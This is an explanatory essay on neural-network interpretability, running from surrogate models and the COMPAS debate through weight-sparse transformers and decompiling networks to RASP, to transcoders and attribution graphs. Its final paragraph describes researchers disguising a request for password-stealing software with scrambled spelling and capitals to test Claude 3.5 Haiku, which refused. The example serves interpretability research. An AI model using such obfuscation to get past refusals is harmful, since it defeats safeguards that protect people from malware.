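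Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, which comparing their answers cannot reveal. Rudin gives a real example. American courts use COMPAS, a secret commercial model, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the fitted model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to predict the scores of a model that uses only those two inputs. Rudin concludes that ProPublica's model could not show which inputs COMPAS used. It also did not show that COMPAS was fair.

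Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those names would suit LIME's finding about the newsgroup messages, which was useful as a summary whether or not the linear model calculated its results as the classifier did.

### Can a false model give understanding?

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that surrogates can explain networks in the same way. He rejects what he calls the "rationalization objection", which holds that a surrogate cannot explain a network because it uses a different algorithm and sometimes gives different answers. Both points also apply to idealised models in science, and philosophers widely agree that those models provide real understanding.

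Sullivan accepts that a false model can be a good explanation but asks what separates good distortions from bad ones. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they did not interact. It explains real gases well at low pressure and high temperature because the interactions make almost no difference under those conditions. Physicists can confirm this by adding correction terms and seeing how little the results change. The law fails at high pressure, where physicists use a different one.

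Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km but that nitrogen from farms spreads much further. The 5 km limit saved computing time but shifted blame from motorists to farmers, and the modellers later removed it. Under the theory of idealisation Sullivan uses, a model may distort only what makes no difference to what it explains.

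By this standard, LIME's explanation of "not great" fails because it leaves out the interaction between the two words that makes the review negative. Sullivan finds that failures are common both among methods that score the importance of inputs and among those that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

So Fleisher's reply defeats the claim that surrogates can never explain, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. Physicists know at which pressures the gas law breaks down, while someone who receives ten weighted words from LIME usually doesn't know when those weights stop applying. A surrogate that closely matched the network on familiar inputs may diverge from it on new ones.

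Frosst and Hinton's work suggests another reply, that a surrogate can be useful even if it explains nothing about the network. Their tree was more accurate than one trained without a network's help, and if it replaces the network, its explanations are true of the model making the decisions. Rudin would have little reason to object, since she accepts using black boxes to explore data on the way to a simpler final model.

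### Why keep the network?

If an explainable model is as accurate as a network, there may be no reason to keep the network. Rudin reports that simple models often do about as well as neural networks when the data come as a table of meaningful quantities, such as debts and late payments. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant.

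Simplicity also prevents errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries on a 130-entry form, about 73% of defendants will have at least one wrong entry. A judge can check three rules by hand and see what the rules leave out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Readable models can become more accurate than opaque ones, because reading them helps people notice what is wrong with the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models, finding false assumptions and correcting the data improved performance much more.

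*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) draws on this experience to argue that developers should always try to build an interpretable model as accurate as the black box when the decisions are high-stakes. Many never try, which Rudin blames on training that concentrates on deep learning, a lack of convenient software, and money, since a company can charge for each prediction of a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy.

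The bank should therefore try to build a simple model from its thirty facts before explaining its network. If the simple model predicts repayment as well as the network does, the bank would need the old network only to account for past refusals.

The case is weaker for images and language. Fleisher notes that many developers see a real advantage for deep networks in recognising images and translating text. Rudin hopes to make image models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. For language, nobody has a short list of rules that can continue an arbitrary sentence, and researchers have instead tried to keep the neural network and change how they train it.

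### Transformers with most of their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections for sending or receiving information, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

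They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as they could by fixing them at their average activations, while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The circuits that remained had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary transformers with the same overall loss.

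The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer computes two signals, one that marks where a quotation opens and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Predicting a new failure is a much harder test of an explanation than matching familiar outputs.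 Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one of these models without choosing tasks in advance. They set a single weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write short Python functions to identify such places. They then tested the best function on new text by restoring the weight only at the places it identified. The function passed only if this undid at least 75% of the effect of zeroing the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

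About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The functions describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so even the weights that passed are only partly explained.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. Even the small circuits each took a researcher about a day of work.

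### Language models with readable parts

Other designs give up less performance by making only parts of the model readable. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), each unit in the feedforward layers combines two signals, A and B, each between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes A × B, which means roughly "A and B", and another computes A × (1 − B), or "A and not B".

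These units are readable only if their signals stay close to 0 or 1, so Oskin at first added a penalty of v(1 − v) for each signal v. The average penalty equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance, where μ is the average signal. The penalty is zero for a good detector that switches between 0 and 1, but also for a signal stuck at 0. The stuck signal was easier to reach, so training produced many dead signals. Adding a second penalty for signals that hardly vary solved the problem.

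In the resulting model, 78% of the feedforward signals were clear detectors that responded to context, and Oskin reports that the model performed as well as a conventional transformer. But a clear detector may still lack a meaning that people can name, and only about half of the feedforward signals led to outputs that corresponded to a recognisable category of words.

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections". Before the model scores possible next tokens, a module splits its internal state into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts that the model learned by itself, and a remainder. Each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If "goal" had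 a score of 6, for example, 3.5 might come from labelled concepts such as football, 1.5 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the model's output scores, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. In the example, concepts would account for 83% of the score and labelled concepts for only 58%. The module also sits at the end of a conventional transformer. It can show that football contributed to the word "goal", but not how the layers below detected that the text was about football. Madsen and colleagues state that people cannot understand the model as a whole.

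The concepts also did not give reliable control over the model at first. When the researchers tried boosting concepts after the main stage of training, about a third never became active. The researchers had to train the model specifically to respond to such changes.

Steerling-8B's average scores on standard tests are below those of most models of similar size:

| Model | Seven tests, before training to follow instructions | Six tests, after that training |
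|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

It is 10% below the average of the other five before instruction training and 26% below afterwards. The others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to the concepts. To isolate the concept module's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the module lowers performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of scale. The evidence is imperfect because the module made up as much as 89% of the smallest models, which probably made the models with concepts appear to improve faster than they would at larger sizes.

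None of these designs explains the networks that people already use. To explain those, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse transformer alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, they gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single. When they used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. This copying is stricter than TREPAN's because the surrogate has to match the network's internal activations as well as its answers. So far, Gao and colleagues have reported results for two simple tasks in a four-layer network.

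## Which small networks have been rewritten as readable programs?

A surrogate fitted to a network's answers, like TREPAN's tree, may not follow the network's steps. Researchers can get closer to those steps by working out what the network's pieces do and writing a program from what they find. They have done this for one family of neurons in an image network and for some complete networks that perform small, exactly defined tasks.

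### Curve detectors written by hand

Olah's team tried this early on with InceptionV1, the image network whose neurons they had been cataloguing. They focused on neurons that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* (2020) explains that they chose curves because these are only slightly more complex than edges, which researchers already agreed early layers detect, and because artificial curves are easy to generate for tests.

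In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced through the weights how the network builds curve detectors out of lines and edges. They then used the same ideas to build a new network from scratch. According to Olah, a small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The handmade neurons responded to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations approximately as the trained ones did.

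Olah presented this as a check that the team was not fooling itself, since a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce working detectors. The replacement test would measure how well InceptionV1 classifies photographs with the handmade neurons in place of its own, and a match on drawn curves does not settle that. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a tool that looks for features spread over several neurons, and found more curve detectors in the network, for orientations that the single neurons did not cover.

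### Addition with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a complete network, a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112. Its sums start again at 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the others right.

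The network does this with angles, much like turning a dial:

1. It turns each number into an angle, wa for the first and wb for the second, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
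4. It does the same for several values of k and adds up the results.

The fourth step is needed because one wave barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. With a single k, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores only about 2.6, because a wrong answer that nearly fits one wave fits another badly.

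Nanda and colleagues tested this account by substitution. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the feedforward layer with short formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Then they replaced the network's final scores with one formula,

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which has five terms and five fitted coefficients αₖ. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did better than the network, which has more than 200,000 parameters. When they instead removed the part of the feedforward layer's output that carries the five waves, the loss rose to 5.27. Blind guessing among 113 answers gives about 4.73.

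The ordinary rule, "add a and b, and subtract 113 if the result is over 112", is even simpler than the trigonometric account and always correct, but it does not describe the network's steps. The evidence for the trigonometric account is that its parts correspond to parts of the network, and that the network fails without those parts.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same mechanism in a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to do this sort of addition with pictures of numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for addition with wraparound, and looks for a more abstract algorithm that covers all of these circuits. An explanation of one trained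 network therefore may not apply to another, even when both give the same answers.

Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work for one small network and one simple task.

### From recurrent networks to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the manual work. Their method, MIPS, converts a recurrent neural network into a Python program. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running memory called the hidden state.

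MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS next converts the weights to a simpler set that leaves the behaviour unchanged. Then it looks for structure in the hidden states. Suppose one number in the hidden state only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the network may be storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added. Once MIPS has recovered such whole numbers, or bits, it can list in a table how each step changes them. Finally, it searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

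In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into just four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, and these turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program that MIPS wrote updates them like this:

new digit = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add binary 11 and 01 (3 and 1), the program works from the right. In the first column, 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. In the second, 1, 0 and the carry give 0 and carry 1 again. The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 100, or 4. This is column addition, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder.

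Michaud and colleagues used a proof tool to verify that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones it was not tested on. This would be hard to prove about the original network. The program's proof does not apply to the network, because small errors in the network's hidden state might build up over a long enough input.

MIPS produced a 100% accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The 62 were favourable cases because they excluded tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly. Small changes to a task often made the method fail. It succeeded with addition in base 2 but failed in bases 3 to 7, and it could keep a running total that wraps around at 3 but not at any number from 4 to 8. In some failures, the hidden states were too noisy to convert to whole numbers. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network seems to have stored its information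 as a continuous quantity.

Rewriting a network as a Python program does not always produce a function that a person can state and reason about. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without its simplifying steps produced a program with five variables that start at values such as 198, −11 and 483, and with update rules like "b − c − d − e + x + 480". With the simplifying steps, MIPS produced a readable program for the same network, which stores the last five numbers and adds them.

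### How to decompile a transformer

In 2021 researchers designed RASP, a programming language whose basic operations can be carried out by a transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes two later projects that linked RASP to real networks. Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformers. The other project trained transformers under constraints that let people convert them into programs afterwards.

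Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went in the opposite direction from Tracr, starting with small transformers trained in the normal way. Their version of the language, D-RASP, has two starting variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. A program builds new variables from these with a few operations:

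- "Select" gives every earlier position a score, for example a high score if its token is the same as the current one.
- "Aggregate" converts the scores to weights that sum to 1 and takes a weighted average over the positions. Together, select and aggregate do the work of an attention head.
- An "element-wise operation" transforms the variables at a single position, as a feedforward layer does.
- "Project" turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

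The decompiler begins by translating the whole transformer exactly. One component stands in the way. Layer normalisation rescales the list of numbers x at each position by dividing it by its own spread:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ϵ) · γ + β

Here x̄ is the average of the list, σ² is its variance, ϵ is a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned. Because σ depends on the input, the formula is not linear. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant γ′ can replace γ/√(σ² + ϵ) with almost no effect on what the network does. They prove that if this holds exactly, a D-RASP program with the same outputs exists, and they show how to compute it from the weights. The proof works like multiplying out brackets in algebra. Each attention head receives the sum of everything earlier parts have written to the residual stream. If normalisation is linear, that sum can be split into separate terms, one for each route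 information can take through the network.

The first program can be enormous because there are so many routes. With four heads per layer, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so 2 variables become 2,000 after three layers and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs a line of code for every pair of variables it might compare. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads has 2,000 × 2,000 pairs, which adds up to about 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues trained one-layer and four-layer networks to find the most frequent character in a string. The one-layer network translated into 56 lines of code, and the four-layer network into 16,201,616.

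The decompiler next prunes every line that makes little difference to the output. It attaches an adjustable gate to each connection, and closing a gate replaces what the connection carried with a constant. Training then adjusts all the gates together to close as many as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's, measured by KL divergence. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the decompiler first prunes connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines, and expands only what is left.

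Both networks that find the most frequent character in a string shrank to the same three-line program. It averages the tokens over all positions to get each character's share of the string, uses these shares as scores, and outputs the character with the highest score.

After pruning, many operations still depend on a learned table of numbers. The decompiler replaces a table with a simple operation from a library, such as "the same token" or "the position just before", only if the program still matches the network. If nothing in the library fits, it rounds the table towards whole numbers and zeros, and a person has to find the pattern.

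Decompilation counts as successful if the final program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. When the answer is a sequence, a match means choosing the same token at every position. If a program agreed with the network on 99% of tokens and its errors were independent, it would match on only about 61% of 50-token answers.

### A program that copies a list

One of the extracted programs comes from a two-layer transformer that learned to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. The input might be a start marker, the numbers 14, 23, 6 and 9, and a separator. The network then has to produce the same four numbers and an end marker. The program has these steps:

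1. At each position, select the position just before it.
2. Copy the token from there into a variable, a1. Each position now holds its own token and the previous one.
3. Select the earlier position whose a1 is the same as the current token.
4. Copy the token at that position into a second variable, a2.
5. Give the token in a2 a high score as the next output.
6. Add a fixed score in favour of the end marker.
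7. Add up the scores and convert them to probabilities.

Suppose the program has just produced 23. In step 3 it selects the position of the 6, because the token before 6 is 23. Steps 4 and 5 then make 6 the next output. After 9, no number is left to copy, so the score from step 6 is enough to make the end marker the next output. Special rules for the markers make 14 the first output after the separator.

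A reader of the program can predict where it would go wrong. If 23 occurred twice in the list, step 3 would select two positions, and the program could not determine which number should come next. It would need another method to copy lists with many repeats, and none of the networks that Huang and colleagues trained on such lists could copy long ones.

The program also handles lists of different lengths with the same few steps, while a circuit diagram of the network would need separate connections to every position where the right number might be.

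Another program avoids the weakness that made the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse transformer fail on long lists. A transformer trained on brackets had to determine which symbols could come next, given that brackets may be nested at most four deep. The decompiled program also works with averages, which give each symbol's share of the text, but it corrects for length by including the share of the start marker. There is exactly one start marker, so its share of n tokens is 1/n. Another opening bracket is allowed if

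share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

Multiplying both sides by n gives the correct rule, that fewer than four brackets are open.

### How many networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They did this because earlier work had suggested that transformers can handle longer inputs than those in their training data if a short RASP program exists for the task. They ran training many times for each task and selected the network that did best on long inputs.

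| Kind of task | Tasks | Best network handled longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting, counting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule, such as balanced brackets) | 17 | 14 | 9 |

They decompiled networks for 17 of 28 tasks. The other 11 include all six tasks whose best network failed on longer inputs. Two of those six are adding binary numbers and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

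The link between decompiling a network and its success on long inputs was weaker in a test of ten networks for each of eight tasks, trained from different random starting weights. One task interleaves three strings of bits and asks for the most common bit in each. Two of its ten networks could be decompiled, although none of the ten handled long inputs well. On another task, all ten networks handled long inputs, but only seven could be decompiled, and those seven gave four different programs.

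The programs are also imperfect replacements. On average, they matched their networks on 95% of inputs and solved the tasks with 95% accuracy. Most of the networks were 98% to 100% accurate, even on the longest inputs. Many of the programs would therefore fail a replacement test that allowed no loss of accuracy.

The number of lines also doesn't capture how much a person has to read. Library entries replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise ones. The program for sorting a list, for example, includes a table of 22,500 scores, one for every pair of the 150 possible numbers. Huang and colleagues could describe the pattern in words, because the highest scores go to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so the program keeps picking the next number up. But their description simplifies the table, and the 95% match is for the program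 with the full table.

### What a failed decompilation means

The decompiler may fail because the network contains no short program, or because the method cannot find it. Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation for networks that fail on longer inputs. They argue that these networks probably rely on a tangle of rules of thumb, and that the failure to decompile them is a finding about transformers rather than a defect of the method.

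Some of their evidence supports this. To check whether the assumption about layer normalisation was the cause, they restored the original normalisation and pruned the networks again. Most of the networks still needed a large share of their connections. In another test, they took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but did badly on long ones, and looked for programs that matched them on short inputs only. They found programs for three, but the other three were too tangled to rewrite even for these inputs.

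The second explanation fits the five formal languages where decompilation failed even though the network worked on long inputs. In all five, the network relied on layer normalisation in a way that no constant could reproduce. One of the five was the bracket task with a maximum depth of three. The decompiler succeeded at depths of two, four and twelve, so a short program probably exists for depth three too. But for another of the five, theory predicts that no program exists in a closely related version of RASP.

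A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows how hard it can be to find a short program in a network's weights. The firm's staff set the weights by hand so that the network would compute MD5, a standard function that scrambles a text into a 16-byte number, and compare the result with a stored value. Solvers received all the weights but no description. One solver, a student called Alex, merged redundant parts to reduce the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. Alex then turned it into a logic problem, which software cut to 20,000 variables but could not simplify further.

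Alex made progress only after wondering what function a puzzle-maker would choose. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, and MD5 was the common one that matched. Alex could then match groups of neurons to the variables in an ordinary MD5 program. Alex also found a mistake, unknown to the network's makers, that gave wrong results for inputs longer than 32 characters. The network implemented a short program, but simplifying it step by step did not reveal that program.

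### Easy cases

Alex succeeded because MD5 was already known, and the researchers in the other cases had a similar advantage. Programmers could write a ripple-carry adder or a copying routine long before anyone extracted one from a network. This makes the right answer easier to recognise, and means the library of simple operations is likely to contain the right pieces. Using trigonometry to do addition was a surprise, but the identities themselves are in school textbooks. Michaud and colleagues hope that methods like theirs will discover entirely new algorithms, which people would have to understand without a familiar version for comparison.

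The small vocabularies also helped. A person can view a 150-by-150 table of scores as a single picture and see a diagonal stripe. For a language model with 100,000 tokens, the same kind of table would have 10 billion entries, and there is no reason to expect one simple pattern in it.

Each task was also clearly defined, so researchers could generate as many examples as they liked, know the right answer to each, and, for addition, check every possible input. But nobody can write down the right continuation of every English sentence, so a program extracted from a language model could only be compared with the model or with samples of text.

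Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that an entire language model could be expressed as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. The steps that copy a list are one candidate. They amount to an induction head, which researchers have found in real language models.

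## Can sparse learned features replace the layers of a language model?

Even if no short program can replace a whole language model, researchers can try to replace the model one layer at a time. They cannot write the replacement layers by hand, so they train them, with a constraint that keeps nearly every unit at zero for any given input. They hope that people can understand the few units that remain active.

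### How the substitutes work

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model. Let x be the list of numbers at that point. The autoencoder converts x to a much longer list z, then uses z to compute an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the list b to reduce the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². Older autoencoders used ReLU instead of TopK and added a penalty, λ Σ |zᵢ|, to this error. The penalty also produces zeros, but Gao and colleagues point out that it shrinks the remaining activations. Researchers call each position in z a feature.

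Suppose x has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: French, with the direction (1, 0); computer code, with (0, 1); and cooking, with (0.6, 0.8). If x is (1.2, 1.6), the features score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only cooking, and the reconstruction is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals x exactly. Someone who read the two numbers in x separately might conclude that the text was French computer code. If x is (1.2, 1.9), cooking scores 2.24 and the reconstruction is (1.34, 1.79), which is close but not exact.

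An autoencoder only copies activations, so it can't explain how a layer produced them. A transcoder does the layer's work. It takes the input x of a feedforward layer and predicts the layer's output y:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training a transcoder reduces the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² between the original layer's output y and the transcoder's output ŷ, while keeping most of the feature activations z at zero. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They were at least as sparse, faithful and easy for people to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

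Each transcoder feature is a small function, e(x) = max(0, v · x + c) · u, which adds a multiple of u to the output if the input x points far enough in the direction v. With v = (0.6, 0.8), c = −1 and u = (2, −1), the input (1.2, 1.6) activates the feature at 1.0 and adds (2, −1) to the output, while the input (0.5, 0.5) adds nothing. To interpret v and u, people look at texts that activate the feature and at the words it makes more likely. If the texts and words fit one idea, people can state the feature's rule, and there is a case for including the feature in E, the class of explainable functions in the replacement test.

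But an ordinary ReLU neuron has exactly the same form, so if features are easier to explain than neurons, the reason must be how researchers train the features.

### Wider than the layer

Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters, has 10,240 neurons in each feedforward layer. One published transcoder for such a layer has about 262,000 features, of which an average of 47 are active per token, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). The transcoder has about 1.3 billion weights, compared with 79 million in the layer. Transcoders of this width for all 34 layers would have about 46 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the whole model.

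A transcoder is therefore simpler than the layer it replaces only in that fewer of its units are active at once. The replacement test limits the size of the whole surrogate, so a transcoder usually fails. It can pass only if we count just the functions used for a single input. Counting this way is reasonable for explaining a single prediction, but less so for predicting what the model will do with texts that nobody has examined.

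If only active units are counted, an autoencoder can also look simpler just by having more features. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder of unlimited width could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, by giving every possible activation its own feature, which would make it a lookup table. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, saw a milder version of this in a small language model. When they enlarged their transcoders from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion, and the additional ones were mostly narrower versions of existing features.

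Researchers call this feature splitting. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found that each feature was active on only some of them. The larger the set of features, the fewer prompts each one tended to cover.

### What a substitution costs

In their 2024 work on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. They placed it five sixths of the way through the model and ran the later layers on its reconstructions. This substitute scored 98.2% by the zero-ablation measure but only 10% by equivalent compute. All of GPT-4's own layers still ran, so the entire loss in performance came from passing the activations through the autoencoder at one point.

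Adding features to an autoencoder reduces its error, but within the GPT-4 family, larger models required larger autoencoders to reach the same error with the same number of active features. Gao and colleagues also fitted their error curves much better when they assumed a minimum error that adding features would not reduce. One possible reason is that part of the activations is unstructured noise.

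Few researchers have reported equivalent compute since. Bushnaq and colleagues reported it for a different kind of substitute, and the only other result they knew of for comparison was GPT-4's. They split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The pieces of each weight matrix add up to nearly the original matrix. For each input, a second network estimates which pieces matter. Training then removes the others in many combinations, including ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, and penalises any change in the output.

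| Pieces left in the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% is not comparable with GPT-4's 10%, because with all the pieces present the model is nearly a copy of itself. The sparse results, in the last two rows, are close to the GPT-4 figure, but they come from replacing all of a tiny model. The decomposition is also fragile. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful removals for 160 steps instead of 20, the KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 to 25.

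The researchers also replaced all four feedforward layers at once with transcoders. For a given number of active units, the transcoders raised the loss more than the weight pieces did. But the researchers had trained the pieces to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders only to reconstruct each layer. When both had the same training goal, the pieces were no longer clearly better, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

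### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues built their substitutes for two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller one with 18 layers. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the input at layer l, then

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D(1→l) a₁ + D(2→l) a₂ + … + D(l→l) aₗ

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The matrices D hold what each feature contributes to a layer's output, and the substitute for the third layer's output is the sum of the contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A version for Haiku with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token,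 had an error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues built the replacement model by substituting these reconstructions for the output of every feedforward layer and keeping the attention layers. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

The replacement model's 50% agreement with the original model depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded tokens that are too easy to predict. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes those tokens. But because the original was right every time on this set, the replacement model's accuracy was also 50%, compared with the original's 100%, so it fails any version of the replacement test with a small ε.

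One reason is that errors accumulate. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its later features receive activations that earlier substitutions have changed.

### What the error terms hide

Ameisen and colleagues therefore base their explanations on a local replacement model instead. They take one prompt, record the difference between each layer's true output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back in. If a layer outputs (2.1, −0.9) and the features give (2, −1), the correction is (0.1, 0.1). They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values for that prompt. The local replacement model's output then matches the original model's exactly for that prompt.

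This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the corrections would make even a transcoder with random weights match. It is more useful to measure how much of the output the features account for.

Ameisen and colleagues use an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence one another and the final prediction. The corrections appear as error nodes, which affect other parts of the graph but have no explanation of their own. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt through features alone. In one example, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders, so even in the better graph, 39% of the influence started at error nodes.

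Sometimes the errors hide what a researcher wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. They could see features related to refusal, but nearly everything active on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. A safety researcher would care most about unusual inputs like this one, which a transcoder is also likely to reconstruct badly.

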